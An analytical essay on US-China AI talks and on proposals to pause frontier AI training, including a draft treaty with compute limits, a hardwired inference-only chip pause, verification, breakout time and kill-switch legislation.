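Trump and Xi agreed in September to hold talks on AI, and the White House said the next exchange would take place by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the American name doesn't mean that the two sides are negotiating about machines far smarter than people. Both governments also announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

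On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The leaders met there for about an hour on November 19, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

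AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds the Chinese news agency's account, in which Xi said the countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". A rule about who decides to fire a weapon covers only deployment, so both countries could follow it and still train larger models as fast as they can.

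In a speech to Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump accepted that AI has some bad elements that need careful handling, but said the United States would not allow any global regulation that could control or restrain it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call for coordination on safety. Xi's position is more favorable to an agreement, but he didn't offer to slow Chinese AI either.

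The chip dispute makes a halt harder to agree on, because the most detailed plans for one depend on the United States and China jointly controlling the supply of AI chips. Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology days before the summit, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

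American voters are more worried than their president. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an AP-NORC poll from early October in which 64% of adults said AI is developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Krueger (2026) argues in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that voters want a pause on AI itself. The poll only partly supports this, because someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might be satisfied with a limit on its pace or with better testing.

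### A treaty that limits training

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to keep everyone from building superintelligence until it is safe to do so, potentially for decades. The two countries would start an executive council, which other powerful states could join later. A technical body would coordinate checks that the parties are keeping to the agreement, and the US and Chinese governments could also make their own checks.

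The treaty first limits the number of operations that anyone may use to train a new model:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

The upper limit is a tenth of the one in the Sanders–Casar bill. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so this treaty would ban training a model like it again. People could still use the existing one. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they think setting the limit too high would be much worse than setting it too low.

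Next, the coalition has to find the chips. Police and intelligence agencies would trace existing ones through sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. New chips are easier to follow, because only a few companies can make them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025), or the equivalent in other models, outside a monitored site.

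Suppose each chip manages 10^15 operations a second in practice. Sixteen chips, which stay below that limit, would reach 10^22 operations in about a week, so their owner could easily carry out a training run that needs approval without getting it. Reaching 10^24, the level at which runs are prohibited, would take about two years. A cheater could try to connect a hundred such groups of chips over the internet, which would reach 10^24 in a week if the connections were fast enough. But ordinary connections are far slower than the cables inside a data center, and buying 1,600 chips for $50 million would be hard to hide from people who track chip sales.

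Inspectors would also have to check whether the chips in monitored sites are training a new model or running an existing one. At first this would require continuing physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips could do some of this checking. Scher and colleagues admit that such checks could leak sensitive information. A government may not want foreign inspectors near computers that it also uses for military planning.

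The treaty's last major part restricts research, because better algorithms would let people build stronger models without exceeding the limits on training. It would prohibit work that leads toward superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. Research is much harder to police than chips, because a new training method can fit in a short document or in someone's head. Inspectors would have to depend mostly on interviews and whistleblowers, but scientists in countries that imprison whistleblowers have good reason to stay silent.

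Members could respond to violations with export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and could disrupt a dangerous project if necessary. Scher and colleagues thought the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but they saw no political will to do so. They warned a year ago that the plan would become less effective the longer governments waited, as hardware became more widely available and AI progress sped up.

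### A pause built into the chips

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper on what they call a hardwired pause. The pause would stop the training of new frontier models for about ten years by changing which chips the world makes. Two of the researchers, the statistician Will Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explain the plan in the Nautilus interview *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

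The plan depends on the difference between training a model and inference, which is the use of a finished model. During inference, the chip calculates an answer from the model's numbers without changing them. Training requires chips to repeatedly work out changes to those numbers and apply them. A manufacturer can therefore build a chip that is good at inference but practically useless for training. In some existing designs, an approved model's numbers are built into the circuits, so nobody can alter them.

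The United States and China would first agree to pause, each on the condition that it could verify the other's compliance. Factories would then stop making chips that can train frontier models and start making inference-only ones. Meanwhile, governments would register the existing training-capable chips and check that their owners had set them up to make training difficult. Once there were enough inference-only chips, the old ones would go out of service.

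The plan's success could depend on a few companies. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen point out that only the Dutch firm ASML sells the most advanced machines for printing chips. Each machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and its mirrors come from a single German company, Zeiss. China has been trying to build the whole supply chain at home and can make the second-best type of printing machine, but Fithian says it still needs other parts from abroad.

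The three researchers concede it may be impossible to detect someone who trains a small model on one computer. But Fithian estimates that OpenAI needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, in a data center larger than Central Park. A cheater would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to go well beyond Astra, and would have to convince the world they were doing something else. Fithian also says all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

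Enforcement would be hardest at the beginning, before inference-only chips are available in large numbers. Fithian admits that the tools for checking older chips are still being developed and will take time to become reliable. Until then, he relies on violations being large enough for inspectors to notice, and on the purchase and tax records companies keep for expensive equipment. Those records would help inspectors find a company's chips, but would be much less useful for finding chips a government had bought in secret.

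Modern reinforcement learning creates another possible gap. A model in training makes huge numbers of attempts at a task, and making those attempts is inference. If inference-only chips could run any model, a cheater could do much of this work on legal chips and need fewer illegal ones. Chips that run only approved models would close this gap and make the pause much stronger, because a model changed by training is no longer the approved one.

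### How better algorithms erode the limits

Neither plan can stop people from finding ways to do more with the same computers. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given performance halves every eight months. At that rate, about 27 months from now, a training run at MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations would produce a model as good as one that takes 10^25 operations today.

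The same arithmetic applies to the hardwired pause. Suppose that when the pause begins, matching Astra takes 100,000 chips running for five months. The table shows how many of the same chips a cheater would need to match it in five months at later dates, depending on how fast algorithms improve.

| Time for algorithms to halve the chips needed | After 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
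| 8 months | 12,500 | About 550 | 3 |
| 2 years | 50,000 | About 18,000 | About 3,100 |
| 4 years | About 71,000 | About 42,000 | About 18,000 |

If training efficiency kept improving at the fastest rate in the table, a ten-year pause would not work, because anyone with a few old chips could match Astra by the end. Researchers discover better methods partly by training large models, so a pause would probably slow this progress, but nobody knows by how much. Approved models could also speed it up by helping people look for better algorithms. Eichengreen and his two co-authors accept that how long a pause could last depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. They say it could last a decade or more, which seems plausible only if that progress slows a lot.

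MIRI's plan deals with algorithmic progress directly by restricting research, but this means policing what scientists may study. A government that finds this unacceptable could instead lower the limits on chips and training as algorithms improve, but it would eventually have to monitor fairly ordinary computers.

*AI breakout time* borrows a measure from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Breakout time is how long a country would need to reach a forbidden goal once it starts to cheat. An agreement works if breakout time is longer than the time others need to notice and respond. A country with 20,000 hidden chips would need 25 months to match Astra if it started at the beginning of the pause. If inspectors discovered the project after six months, other governments would have 19 months to act. If better algorithms halved the number of chips needed, the breakout time would fall to 12.5 months,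 leaving them six and a half months.

The Iran agreement broke down for political reasons that, the same post argues, had little to do with this part of its design. That may be true, but an AI treaty would have to survive changes of government too, and good inspections wouldn't help if a new president withdrew.

### The benefits people would lose

Scher and colleagues list the loss of beneficial AI abilities first among the drawbacks of their proposed treaty, and they also expect it to hurt industry and financial markets. Some of the most valuable uses of AI might depend on models that the treaty would stop anyone from training. They reply that racing to superintelligence is worse, but this persuades only people who already think the danger is large.

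The hardwired pause would do less damage to the AI that people use now, because factories would keep making chips for it. Chips built around one model are a poor investment today because a better model soon replaces it, but they would be more attractive if no replacement were coming. The researchers also suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves" that could still have training-capable chips, which could matter for safety as well as medicine. Safety researchers often need to train models to test their ideas, so much of the pause would be wasted if they couldn't. But someone could also use any of these preserves to train a forbidden model.

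### Who would control the off switch?

Enforcing a halt requires power that could itself be dangerous. In MIRI's plan, two governments would initially run the council, and their agencies would search for computers all over the world. If chips ran only approved models, whoever approved the models would have great influence over what AI can tell people. A government could reject models that criticize it.

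Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed agreement would create some routes to authoritarian rule, but they think the current course creates more, since a company or country that controlled a superintelligence could have far more power than the agreement's inspectors. The comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is close. If it is decades away or impossible, people would be accepting a concentration of power without preventing a larger one any time soon.

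The United States is already debating whether the government should be able to halt individual AI models. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) describes a July proposal that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut off a model that cost at least $100 million to train. A company could face fines of up to $20 million a day. The bill exempts incidents during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). The Hugging Face attack began in a test of hacking ability, so a company might claim the exemption for a similar attack.

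Frazier (2026) objects in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that kill-switch proposals leave it "dangerously unclear" who may use the switch, what it turns off and when that is justified. Lawmakers could reduce the danger by requiring a court to review each shutdown order within days, or by letting orders expire. An international council would need similar limits, but no world court could easily impose them on the United States and China.

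### Secret projects and countries that stay out

The more chips remain, the harder it is to be sure that nobody is misusing them. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute* argues that this doubt would tempt governments to spy on people and start secret projects. It proposes dismantling AI compute systematically, which would also remove most of the AI that people use today. The hardwired pause is a compromise that removes only the chips that can train frontier models.

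Doubt could also lead to war. According to the same essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, said in 2023 that countries should be willing to bomb each other to stop superintelligence, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, later co-wrote a paper arguing that countries might go to war for this reason. Supporters of a halt can reply that this danger exists even without a treaty, and that inspections reduce it by giving governments another way to learn what their rivals are doing. But if a treaty commits countries to disrupting forbidden projects, an inspector's mistake could start a conflict.

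If China refused to take part, Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American pause. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is more optimistic about the US slowing down alone. It puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind, but estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American companies closely. Chinese developers can train on the output of American models, adopt efficiency gains that American companies have proven, and read about promising techniques in researchers' blog posts. Spies can also steal secrets. If American companies released new models later, Chinese companies would have less to copy.

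This doesn't contradict the six-month estimate, because even a developer that copies can catch up with a rival that has stopped completely. But catching up is easier than advancing further alone. The ChinaTalk analysis, which covers slower development and delayed releases, makes a good case that the United States could take those steps first without losing its lead. It gives much less support to a long American halt.

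### What happens when the pause ends?

A pause can lead to a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. If companies keep buying better computers while they aren't allowed to train larger models, they can then use all that hardware at once. A commenter on the AI Impacts website noted that computing power would keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone paused frontier AI.

Suppose the stock of training chips doubles every year, and better algorithms halve the number of chips needed to train a given model every two years. After a three-year pause, developers would have eight times the hardware and methods nearly three times as efficient, so they could train the next model with about 23 times as much effective computing power. Researchers would have had three years to study the old models, but they might have learned little that applies to such a powerful new one.

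The hardwired pause removes most of the hardware part of this jump, because factories stop making training chips and old ones go out of service. In this example, only the nearly threefold gain from algorithms would be left, at least until factories started making training chips again. Governments could also end any pause gradually, for example by doubling the permitted amount of training every six months and checking each new generation of models. They would still need the inspectors and would have to resist pressure from companies that wanted to go faster.

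Other people fear that a pause would never end. An OpenAI employee who signed "Pacing the Frontier" under the name viemccoy promised to fight against "a bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates". The two conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence could easily become such gates, since a skeptical minority of scientists could deny a consensus indefinitely. The hardwired pause has a planned length, which protects people from a permanent ban, but ten years might pass without anyone solving the safety problem. It would also be hard to end early, because factories would need time to start making training chips again. That delay makes cheating harder, but it would be a drawback if researchers discovered in the third year that the fear was exaggerated.

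Bostrom warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. In his model, safety research goes fastest once the finished system exists, so researchers would learn less per month during a pause years earlier. If that pause produced no visible results, voters and companies might refuse to accept another one later, when it would be more useful. A pause that bound only careful developers would also let others take the lead. These are reasons to choose the timing and scope of a pause carefully, but they don't rule one out.

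### Building the brakes first

Many people who don't want to stop AI now still want governments to be able to. When Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, signed the July letter, he said he didn't know whether a slowdown would be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave much the same reason. This position appeals to people who disagree about the danger, because someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% can support giving governments this ability as readily as someone who puts it at 50%.

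Governments would need time to prepare a register of AI chips, inspectors who understand data centers, and tools that can distinguish training from inference without revealing what a company's models are doing. They could test these tools before any treaty existed. For example, the United States and China could each let the other's experts inspect one data center, where the hosts would secretly run a small training job to see whether the visitors noticed. Even a failed exercise would be useful, since it would show which methods don't work before a treaty relied on them. The new channel for reporting incidents is a modest start.

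The ability to stop could also make it easier for rivals to trust each other. A government that would hold back only if its rival did too has little reason to rely on a promise it can't check, but it might act on an inspection report. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wants to start with more domestic openness about training runs and companies' internal use of AI, because voters and lawmakers can't decide how fast AI should advance without that information.

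Nate Soares of MIRI thinks the letter is too mild. He says that if experts disagreed about a bridge's safety the way they disagree about AI, the authorities would close the bridge immediately. This is a good reply to people who think expert disagreement is a reason to do nothing. But a city controls its bridges, and drivers can take another road. No government controls every frontier developer, so even someone who agrees with Soares about the danger needs most of the tools the signatories want.

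He also doubts that better security and oversight would restrain an AI that was rapidly improving itself. If he is right, the brakes are useful only if governments apply them before that point, and the letter doesn't specify what should prompt them to. Companies could endorse preparations for years while each new model looked just safe enough to train. Governments could guard against this by deciding in advance which events would trigger a stop, such as a second attack on an outside company or a model that its developers can no longer monitor. They would agree on a trigger more easily before anyone knew whose model would meet it.
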